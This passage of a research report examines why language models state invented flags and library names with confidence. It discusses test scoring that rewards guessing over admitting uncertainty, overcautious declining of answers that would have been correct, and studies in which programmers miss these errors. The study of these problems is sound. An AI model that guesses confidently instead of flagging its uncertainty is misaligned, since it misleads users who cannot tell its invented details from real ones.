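Errors in commands and library calls were most common for details that are rare, new or specific to one version. GPT-4o handled common cloud functions well and rare ones badly, and the open models in KaliBench could usually name the right security tool but not its flags. In LibEvoBench, even GPT-5.5 did worse on functions that had changed.

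None of these studies measures how often current chatbots invent flags when people ask everyday questions. Westenfelder and colleagues used ordinary commands, but their models date from 2024 or earlier, and their score doesn't separate invented flags from other mistakes. Li and colleagues tested models from 2026, but on security tools that most people never use, and with requests that a model had written. The choice of program probably matters more than sloppy wording, since adding grammatical errors and leaving out words lowered the average score by only about 3 points in tests without extra help. The web has far more text about `cp` and `sort` than about most security tools, so the everyday rate of invented flags is probably well below KaliBench's failure rate.

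## Why models state invented details with confidence

`rsync` has a `--dry-run` flag, but `cp` doesn't, because GNU's developers turned down a request for one. Nobody can work this out by reasoning. If the fact was rare in a model's training data, the model can fall back on naming conventions. That explains what invented flags look like, but not why the model presents them as real instead of answering "I don't know."

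### Facts that follow no rule

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call details of this kind arbitrary facts. Their main example is a birthday, which a model can't work out from other people's birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, none in the right season.

Other errors occur on questions that can be answered by following a rule, such as counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 also answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably. But reasoning can't produce a birthday that was missing from the training text. That may be why errors about libraries and projects made up an unusually large share of DeepSeek-R1's errors in the hand-graded sample.

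Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do the easier task, by accepting the statements whose probability is above some cutoff. Suppose it judges a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The paper proves that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging:

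error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when judging

If the training text gives a model no way to tell a program's real flags from plausible fakes, the model will also write fakes. The exact version of this claim subtracts two terms. The first is small when each question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. The second is small when the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities roughly match how often things turn out to be true. The usual training method pushes models towards calibration at this stage.

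How often the model lacks a fact depends on how much its training text leaves out, which can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text has 1,000 statements about what various flags do, and 200 of them concern a flag mentioned nowhere else. New flags were still appearing in about one of every five statements, so about 20% of further statements from the same source would probably concern flags that the text never covered. The 200 flags seen once indicate how many others the model never saw, but they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorized them.

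Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The 20% error rate is approximate because the full theorem also subtracts an allowance for sample size. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a simpler version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

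Flags fit this theory only partly, because the theorem assumes that the right answers follow no pattern, whereas many programs use `-v` for detailed output and `--help` for help. A guess based on convention is therefore right more often than the theorem allows for, but when it is wrong, it looks more convincing than a random date would. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a model needs to generalize to reason flexibly, but risks inventing things when it extrapolates beyond its training data. The measurements broadly agree with this account. GPT-4o did far worse on rare cloud functions than on common ones, and models from four companies invented some of the same package names, as one would expect if they had learned the same conventions.

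Training text also contains little about what doesn't exist. Manuals list the flags a program has, but lists of the flags it lacks, such as GNU's page of rejected requests, are rare. In the second stage of training, models imitate example answers. Gao and colleagues point out that this stage gives the model no explicit signal about what it must not write, and may even reinforce wrong details that occur often in the examples.

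Invented details are still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that would never invent anything. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows for this system because the system isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Model developers can therefore train one to decline to answer, which leaves the question of why they haven't done so more thoroughly.

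### What a wrong guess costs on a test

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the tests used to evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses when unsure ranks above one that says "I don't know", even though the second never misleads anyone.

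"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A guess with a 40% chance of being right then averages 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so the model should decline to answer. With a 75% chance of being right, a guess averages 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as declining.

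| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess with a 40% chance | Value of a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers, but most AI tests don't. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

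One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and passes if its change satisfies the project's tests. OpenAI has since stopped using the best-known version, but for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and signs that models had seen the tasks in training. Newer coding benchmarks still score failure as 0. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a submission earns points for meeting criteria but gets 0 if it fails any essential one. An agent that reported it couldn't do the task would presumably get 0 too.

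At least one influential ranking is an exception. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on factual questions, 5% to not guessing, and 25% to coding tasks.

The arithmetic and the prevalence of pass/fail scoring are beyond dispute, but it is less certain how much of the guessing in actual products comes from that scoring. Kalai and colleagues didn't compare a model trained with penalties to one trained without them. For code, pass/fail tests also discourage some guessing, because a program that calls an invented function usually crashes and gets no credit. Training on such tests therefore rewards a model for learning the real names, but not for admitting which names it is unsure of. That would produce models that are accurate about the libraries in their training tasks and still guess about everything else.

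### Questions that assume something false

`cp` has no flag that shows what it would copy without copying it. If a user asks for one, any `cp` flag given in reply is wrong, and only a reply that rejects the assumption is right, for example by pointing the user to rsync. Such a question differs from those in Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer that a lucky guess can find.

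Such questions probably make a model more likely to invent a flag, because replies to "which flag" questions on web pages usually name one. People seldom ask "which flag" unless they have some reason to think one exists. Kalai and colleagues mention a related misleading question, whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. It suggests that one must be heavier, and they list it among prompts that may mislead a model because similar ones are rare in training text.

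A request for code can contain the same kind of assumption as a question. The people who asked ChatGPT for a "reverse phone number lookup script" assumed that such a script could work, and ChatGPT answered as if it could. A reply saying it couldn't would have been more useful, but would have looked less helpful than 20 lines of Python.

If a user misspells a library name and asks for code that uses `reqeusts`, the model can silently correct it to `requests`, which is almost certainly what the user wants. If the model copies the misspelling into an install command, the user may install a stranger's package. But the model can't always assume a typing error, because an unfamiliar name may belong to a company's private library or to a package newer than its training cutoff, and the model can't distinguish such a name from one that doesn't exist.

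The package counts don't measure how much a false assumption adds to the error rate. The prompts that Churilov reused came from real questions and real packages, so they could contain false assumptions only by accident. A fair experiment would need matching questions about real and nonexistent features, because a model can also make the mistake of rejecting a true assumption. Codex did this in the windscreen wiper test when it called a solvable task impossible.

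### Confidence inside the model

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if some internal signal distinguishes answers it has learned from answers it is inventing. There is good evidence that models have such a signal, but it doesn't reliably affect what they write.

The probabilities a model uses to generate its answer are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023 and found that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred replies. Kalai and colleagues reprint these results. Each question had four options labelled A to D, so the whole answer was a single letter.

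Code is harder to assess in this way. Generating a program involves hundreds of such probabilities, and many of them concern choices that don't affect whether it works, such as variable names. Klassert (2026) notes in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* that output probabilities are often a poorly calibrated guide to correctness. They still contain some information, and the selective documentation search that improved GPT-4o's calls to cloud functions relied partly on them.

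Klassert had four open models write programs for two benchmarks and ran the benchmarks' tests to learn which programs were correct. Klassert then trained small separate programs, called probes, to predict from the models' hidden states whether the code would pass. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far while a model writes.

The probes performed best on a benchmark of algorithm problems, where they reached an AUROC of 0.90. This means that, given a randomly chosen correct program and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the probe rates the correct one higher 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A probe that used the model's internal state at a single point in the text did as well as more complex ones that used the whole sequence. The internal state therefore contains a good deal of information about whether the model's code works before anyone tests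 it.

The probes were worse at finding the faulty line than at judging a whole program, but when given a program known to be wrong, they ranked the point of failure among their top three candidates in up to 81% of cases. Performance also dropped in some settings when Klassert applied probes to different kinds of tasks, and the problem largely remained for real software projects. That matters for everyday use, since few people ask chatbots for contest algorithms. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks programs, so a probe with a high score can still be badly off if someone reads its output as the probability that a program is correct.

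A chatbot user sees only the wording of the reply, not the model's internal signal. The user can ask the model whether it is sure, but in the 2024 package study, asking hardly helped CodeLlama and helped DeepSeek Coder only a little. Both are small, old models, and current ones may judge their own answers more accurately. Still, that result and the one from Klassert's probes together suggest that a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signal, and training that rewards confident answers would tend to widen the gap.

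### Guess rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly. In October 2026 the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though Google had made the two Gemini models available only to selected users at the time (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had been at 50%, so newer models don't always guess less.

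The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. On accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2. A model that can answer most questions correctly has few left to guess on, so it can guess on most of those and still be right far more often than wrong.

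The table uses the October results to calculate outcomes over 100 questions. Carbon answered 58% correctly and Argon 48%. Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, which matches the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and guess rate of 50% therefore imply an accuracy of about 65%. The last column applies the 3-point penalty from the 75% threshold. All figures are rounded.

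| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers and Argon the fewest wrong ones. Opus 5.5 leads if wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon leads if each one loses 1 or 3 points, and Argon leads if each one loses 9. The models weren't told about a 3-point or 9-point penalty, and might have declined to answer more often if they had been. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on at most about 21 of 100 questions, if its accuracy is at least as high as Opus 5.5's, as its ranking implies.

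These rates cover all topics, and neither article from Artificial Analysis gives a separate rate for software. Its separate coding index measures whether agents complete tasks. Opus 5.5 led that index in October with 62 points, ahead of Carbon with 59, despite guessing far more often than Carbon on factual questions. A coding agent can often run its code and find out that a guess was wrong, but a model can't check its answers this way on the factual test. The guess rates are therefore most relevant to someone who asks a chatbot how a tool works and gets an answer from memory. Even then, the rate for questions about flags or library functions could be well above or below the overall figure.

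### The cost of declining

More cautious models also withhold correct answers. If a model declines ten questions, each of which it had a 40% chance of answering correctly, it withholds about six wrong answers and four right ones, and the user never learns which questions it would have answered correctly.

Google's models provide some evidence for this. On an older set of questions in September 2026, Argon guessed at a rate of 15%. It answered 50% correctly, 5 points fewer than the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The stronger model is unlikely to know less, so it probably withheld some answers that would have been right. GPT-6 Astra guessed at a rate of 51% on the same questions and answered 63% correctly. Per 100 questions, Argon gave 13 fewer right answers than GPT-6 Astra and about 11 fewer wrong ones, and their net scores were almost equal,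 at 42 and 43.

GPT-6 Astra had a guess rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this improvement did not reduce accuracy. Developers can therefore cut guessing a great deal without reducing the number of right answers. But GPT-6 Astra may also have more knowledge, which could have offset right answers lost by guessing less. Separating the two effects would require giving one model the same questions under different stated penalties for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

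Declining also helps only if a model declines the questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. In Churilov's package study, GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, yet it had the highest rate of invented packages per mention. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable code for only 1.3% of the prompts and had the lowest rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave no usable code for 18.8%, had the second-lowest. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money. But how often these models declined didn't closely follow how unsure they were of package names.

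For programming questions, the right threshold depends on what would happen if the answer were wrong. A guess at a `cp` flag with a 40% chance of being right is useful if the worst outcome is an error message and ten lost seconds, but the same odds are unacceptable for a command that deletes files. A single guess rate for all topics or a test with one fixed penalty can't account for that difference.

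Kalai and colleagues mention that, besides answering flatly or refusing, a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask the user a question. For example, "`cp` may not have a preview option, so check `man cp`; rsync has `--dry-run`" states the rsync option plainly and marks the claim about `cp` as uncertain. This keeps most of the value of a guess if the hedges appear where the model is actually uncertain. A warning under every answer would be no more informative than a uniformly confident tone. Access to a manual or a search engine helps more directly because it can replace the guess with a fact, but Kalai and colleagues point out that pass/fail scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

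## Experiments with readers: who notices the errors

Kabir and colleagues, whose audit found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, also tested how often programmers notice such errors. They recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer, with three to eight years of programming experience. Eight called themselves proficient, three competent and one a beginner.

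### Twelve programmers and 56 pairs of answers

Participants read Stack Overflow questions and rated how familiar they were with each topic. They then read ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer, in random order and identical formatting, and rated each for correctness, usefulness and other qualities. Finally, they chose the answer they preferred and guessed which one was ChatGPT's. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each person had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or around four minutes per question.

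Participants rated 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from a human. When ChatGPT's answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The 77% figure shows that errors didn't put participants off ChatGPT's answers much, but it doesn't show that they liked its wrong answers better than its right ones. The experiment used eight questions drawn at random from the audit, and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly, so someone who picked among its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 20 of the 56 pairs (35%). Roughly 15 of those answers were wrong, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from random picking, and the difference could easily be chance.

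On average, participants still rated the human answers higher, giving them 4.4 out of 5 for correctness compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. They also correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mostly from its formal style and length. Some of them probably accepted wrong answers that they knew or suspected had come from a chatbot.

All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, seven looked up terms they didn't know, and four compared the two answers to see which made more sense, which someone who has asked only a chatbot can't do. Participants also knew that their job was to judge correctness, which people in the middle of a task may forget to do. But they had little time and no stake in the result.

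### Why the wrong answers appealed

In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe wrong answers. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of ChatGPT's and human answers to 2,000 other questions, using a program that counts words in categories such as emotion and cause. ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language. They had 24% more causal words, such as "because", and 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps". Words expressing certainty, such as "always", were no more common than in the human answers, so the confident tone seems to come partly from using fewer tentative words.

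ChatGPT's answers also mentioned risk less, and Kabir and colleagues conclude that people on Stack Overflow warn each other about side effects more often than ChatGPT did. For someone about to run a `find` command that deletes files, such a warning could matter more than anything else in the answer.

This analysis fits what the participants said, but it doesn't prove that wording caused their mistakes. It compares ChatGPT with people, not right answers with wrong ones, and the researchers didn't show anyone the same wrong answer in two tones. The analysis also describes GPT-3.5, and newer models may hedge more or less.

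### Lack of expertise as an explanation

Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for errors they had missed. But Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between how familiar participants were with a topic and how many errors they missed.

The simplest explanation is that the experiment was too small to show whether knowing a topic helps people spot wrong answers. If five-eighths of the 56 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer, there were about 35 chances to miss one. Suppose people missed half of the wrong answers on unfamiliar topics and a quarter on familiar ones. With 35 ratings split evenly between the two, a standard test would detect that large difference only about one time in three. Participants could also skip questions on topics they didn't know, which would have removed the cases where a lack of expertise mattered most. The six who said they didn't know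 enough may also be mistaken about why they missed the errors, since that is a natural thing to say on learning that one was wrong.

A sample of 12 is enough to show that reasonably experienced programmers can miss errors even when they are looking for them and can run the code. It can also reveal reasons that researchers hadn't thought of, but it can't give a reliable rate. With 35 ratings, the uncertainty around the 39% runs from roughly 25% to 56%, and the true range is wider because the same few people rated the same five wrong answers. With 11 students and one professional, the sample also can't show how beginners compare with experts.

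### A larger test of reading

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about its result. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a given condition is false. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers had to say whether each assertion fitted its function and how confident they were.

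One function returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right result is `[1]`, but the wrong assertion keeps both copies of the 1 from the first list and expects `[1, 1]`. The error appears only when the first list has repeats. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion said it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version said it was right.

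Across all the functions, the programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. The pattern didn't hold for every function. For one about matching parentheses, 82% caught the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

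Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted who judged correctly. This is stronger evidence than the same result from 12 people. But most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so it provides little evidence about complete beginners. Assertions are also denser than most of what people ask chatbots for, so the result may not apply to more typical requests.

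The experiment also varied the explanations, which Kabir and colleagues had not done. Some assertions came with an accurate plain-English comment, some with a vague or wrong one, and some with none. Even accurate comments didn't make people significantly better at judging the assertions. Accuracy was 54% with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions and 63% with no comment, although only the drop relative to accurate comments was statistically significant. Confidence nevertheless rose from 3.99 to 4.25. A vague explanation can therefore make readers more confident in a judgement without making it more accurate. This is more direct evidence than the word counts for what Kabir's participants said about themselves.

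*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 others at work. All but one of the 116 had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Here too, seniority did not determine how well developers understood the code. Their understanding depended on whether they had written it themselves or it followed their team's conventions. Those who said they read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, but careless readers may also discover fewer of the bugs they accept.

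### Security mistakes

Experience seems to matter more when people have to produce a working program than when they only judge one. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, a series of short tasks in which it is easy to write code that works but isn't secure. Thirty-three of them could use Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

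| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

The AI group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes the AI group's code as significantly less secure. But in the analysis that combined all five tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, when the usual requirement is less than 0.05). In the corresponding analyses of single tasks, no difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the paper's correction for running several tests.

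The overconfidence result was more consistent. On every task, the AI group was on average more confident than the other group that its solutions were secure. Within the AI group, people with insecure solutions trusted the AI more. On the folder task, their trust averaged 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people whose solutions were secure. One participant, unsure about a requirement for the encryption key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

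Perry and colleagues also found some evidence that specific knowledge helps. On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the AI's outputs into their solutions, while those without it copied 22%. On the database task, the figures were 7% and 25%. On the signing and folder tasks, the two groups copied at about the same rate. Across all tasks, people who had never taken a security class wrote less secure code, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

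A newer and larger experiment did not find that AI made code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 freelance and other developers online to build a small website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers gave each program up to five points for avoiding common security flaws. The 138 programs that worked averaged 1.8 points without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. Those differences could be due to chance, but they run in the opposite direction from Perry's. The results may differ because of better models, or because the tasks and participants were different.

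Gemini seems to have helped participants avoid some flaws but not others. About 19% of the programs written with it stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without it. But well over 90% of the programs in every group did not check that a request came from the user, which lets another website act in the user's name. Most participants accepted this omission, or made it themselves, even though they were instructed to pay attention to security.

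More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. According to the paper's table of results, each additional 4.9 years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a given flaw by 23%, although its text also gives 43%. Security experience made no clear difference, and people without it scored slightly higher, at 2.2 points compared with 2.0. Eleven of the Gemini users said they had relied on their own knowledge to check its output. But the analysis combined people who used AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers caught more of Gemini's mistakes. They may simply write more secure code themselves.

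*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared the coding assistant Copilot with a more independent agent and had a similar result, with the same limitation. More experienced programmers generally completed more tasks correctly and seemed to gain more from the agent.

### Beginners and people who don't program

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, watched 21 students in a first programming course solve a problem with Copilot and ChatGPT, and recorded where on the screen they looked. The program had to read a series of numbers and report whether more of them were positive or negative. Twenty students finished within the 35 minutes allowed, but ten ran into difficulties such as misunderstanding the problem or sticking with a solution that couldn't work. These students accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, while the others accepted about a quarter.

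One student misread the task and set out to count even and odd numbers. After the student named two variables accordingly, Copilot supplied a nearly complete program for the wrong problem. The student asked ChatGPT why the program failed, and ChatGPT pointed out that some variables had no starting value. The student fixed one and concluded that the program now worked. The student returned to the task description more than five times before noticing the word "positive", and then reached a correct solution in less than three minutes. Both tools had given reasonable help for the input they had, which made the misreading look like a small bug.

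Several students also overestimated what they had done. One got stuck, rebuilt the program to match ChatGPT's solution, and said afterwards that ChatGPT had helped "validate my initial problem solving". Prather and colleagues call this an illusion of competence.

The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the tools added to the students' difficulties. In an earlier study, 31 students worked on the same problem without AI and had five kinds of difficulty. Prather and colleagues saw all five again, plus three new ones, such as constant interruptions by Copilot's suggestions. Students with lower grades had more of the new difficulties, but they probably would have struggled without AI too.

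Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, saw a similar divide among eight novice machine learning engineers debugging a program with ChatGPT. The engineers sometimes directed ChatGPT and sometimes followed its lead. Someone who can't read the code may have no choice but to follow. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review, cites a study in which students in a first course succeeded at only 32.5% of tasks that tested their understanding of AI-written code.

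People who don't program have to rely on a description of what the code does. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals an AI's analyses of sales data, explained in plain English. Each task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who found the most problems would earn a bonus. Participants caught none of the flaws consistently. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Participants were more likely to notice a wrong step than a missing one. Most didn't object when an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, though they worked in marketing and needed no technical knowledge to see the gap.

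*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 non-coders, novices and professional developers who build software by describing it to an AI. It found that all three groups were similarly aware of the risks, but their ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code depended on experience.

### What a non-expert lacks

In one of Virk and Liu's tasks, the AI's code called `RandomForestRegressorFit`, which doesn't exist in the Python library scikit-learn. The correct name is `RandomForestRegressor`, and fitting it to the data is a separate step. Someone who uses the library regularly would probably notice the error, but a marketing manager would find both names equally strange. Virk and Liu assumed non-programmers couldn't detect such errors and hid the code from them, so the study didn't test that assumption.

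It is a safe assumption about people who can't read code, but less so about programmers in general. Invented names follow real conventions, so `cp --dry-run` looks right to anyone who has used rsync. Only someone who knows `cp` itself has a reason to doubt it. General experience might even make an invented name more convincing. That could be one reason years of experience predict so little in the reading experiments, though none of these studies tested it either.

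A reader who suspects an answer is wrong needs to know what to search for. If a list of scores has 10 before 9, a search for "numeric sort" leads to `sort -n`, but a beginner may not know that sorting numbers as text is a common problem with a name. Seven of Kabir's participants looked up unfamiliar terms from the answers, which helps readers check what an answer says but not find what it leaves out.

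The evidence on vocabulary comes from a related task, writing prompts. According to *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), earlier research attributed novices' poor prompts partly to a lack of effective vocabulary, which suggests that the same gap hampers their searches. In Windows Central's *I'm using AI to try and learn PowerShell*, the writer, a beginner, hadn't told the AI that he was using PowerShell 7 rather than the older Windows PowerShell, and he got repeated error messages before the code worked. An experienced user would probably have named the version in the first question.

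To expose a silent failure, the reader also has to think of a test that triggers it. A test of the `sort` command has to include both a 9 and a 10, and a test of the assertion about common items has to include a list with a repeated number. Choosing such cases requires some idea of what might be wrong, and faulty code often passes the test that is easiest to think of.

This happened to two of Perry's participants. One received message-signing code that failed with an error because it didn't load the library it needed. The participant added the missing line, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code, which signed messages correctly but not securely. The other participant's tests of the C function didn't reveal that it reserved too little memory for its result.

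Even fairly experienced programmers tend to look for counterexamples only once they are suspicious. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it, but mostly to confirm a doubt they already had. Programmers are therefore less likely to run the test that would expose an error when an answer raises no doubt.

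Beginners can do more when someone else supplies the test. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a first course on C. The students wrote prompts, and a system ran the AI's code against hidden tests. If the code passed, the system usually swapped it for a version with one small bug, such as a sorting loop that starts in the wrong place, and showed the student that it failed. Students often edited the buggy code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than after failures caused by their own prompts. The study had no group without tests, so it can't show how many students would have noticed the bugs unaided. None of these studies compared the tests that novices and experts write for themselves.

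When something fails, the reader has to work out whether the answer was wrong or they used it wrongly. An expert who gets an error from `cp --dry-run` can be fairly sure that the flag caused it. A beginner may suspect a typo, a missing program or a misunderstanding. One of Prather's students said that ChatGPT hadn't given the right answer at first, "but that was my fault". The student was partly right, because they had pasted in code without asking a question. The student who counted even and odd numbers made the opposite mistake, looking for faults in the code when they had misread something themselves.

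These are observations of individual students, so the idea that beginners generally blame the wrong thing is mostly inference. Pădurean's results suggest that they can sometimes identify the cause. The system never told students whether a failure came from a planted bug or from their prompt, but they edited the code more often in the first case and reworded the prompt more often in the second. They may have done this without working out the cause, since a planted bug left the program nearly right and so easier to fix by hand. They also had a failing test and a warning that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and a beginner alone with a chatbot may have neither.

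## What the errors cost developers and maintainers

A developer who notices an error in an AI answer has to correct it or start again, and one who misses it may later have to trace the problems it causes. Most published figures on this extra work come from asking developers. A few come from timing developers at work or from project records, and the measured times don't always match what developers believe.

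### What developers report

Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses, including 14,304 to a question about how far people trust the output of AI tools in their work. Of those who answered that question, 48% trusted the output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. 7% trusted it for important decisions too, and 12% didn't trust it for most of their work.

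Stack Overflow combines everyone except the last group and the undecided, and reports that 87% had "some level of trust", compared with 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2025 question used a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". A developer who checks every line might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind.

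In the most popular answer, trust depends on checking, which takes time and works badly for silent failures. Some of that checking happens on Stack Overflow, which reports in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that 16% of people visit more to check the sources behind AI answers, though 64% visit less for simple questions.

The 2025 survey asked more directly about problems with AI tools. People could tick any they had encountered, and 66% ticked "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". The second most common problem, ticked by 45%, was that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Nearly a quarter of the 31,476 respondents ticked that they didn't use AI tools regularly. If those people ticked nothing else, the shares among regular users would be about 86% and 59%.

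Other accounts of the same survey give different numbers. The discrepancy seems to start with Stack Overflow, whose results page, *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), does not match its blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

| Finding | Results page | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions are "almost right, but not quite" | 66% | 45% |
| Debugging or fixing AI code takes more time | 45% | 66% |
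| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 33% | 29% |

The results page is the better source because its text matches the answer counts printed beneath it. The blog post has probably swapped the first two figures. The 33% for trust combines the 3.1% who highly trusted the output with the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. The blog's 29% may count only those who somewhat trusted it, with the decimal dropped. The 2026 survey gives 31% for the same year, which matches neither figure.

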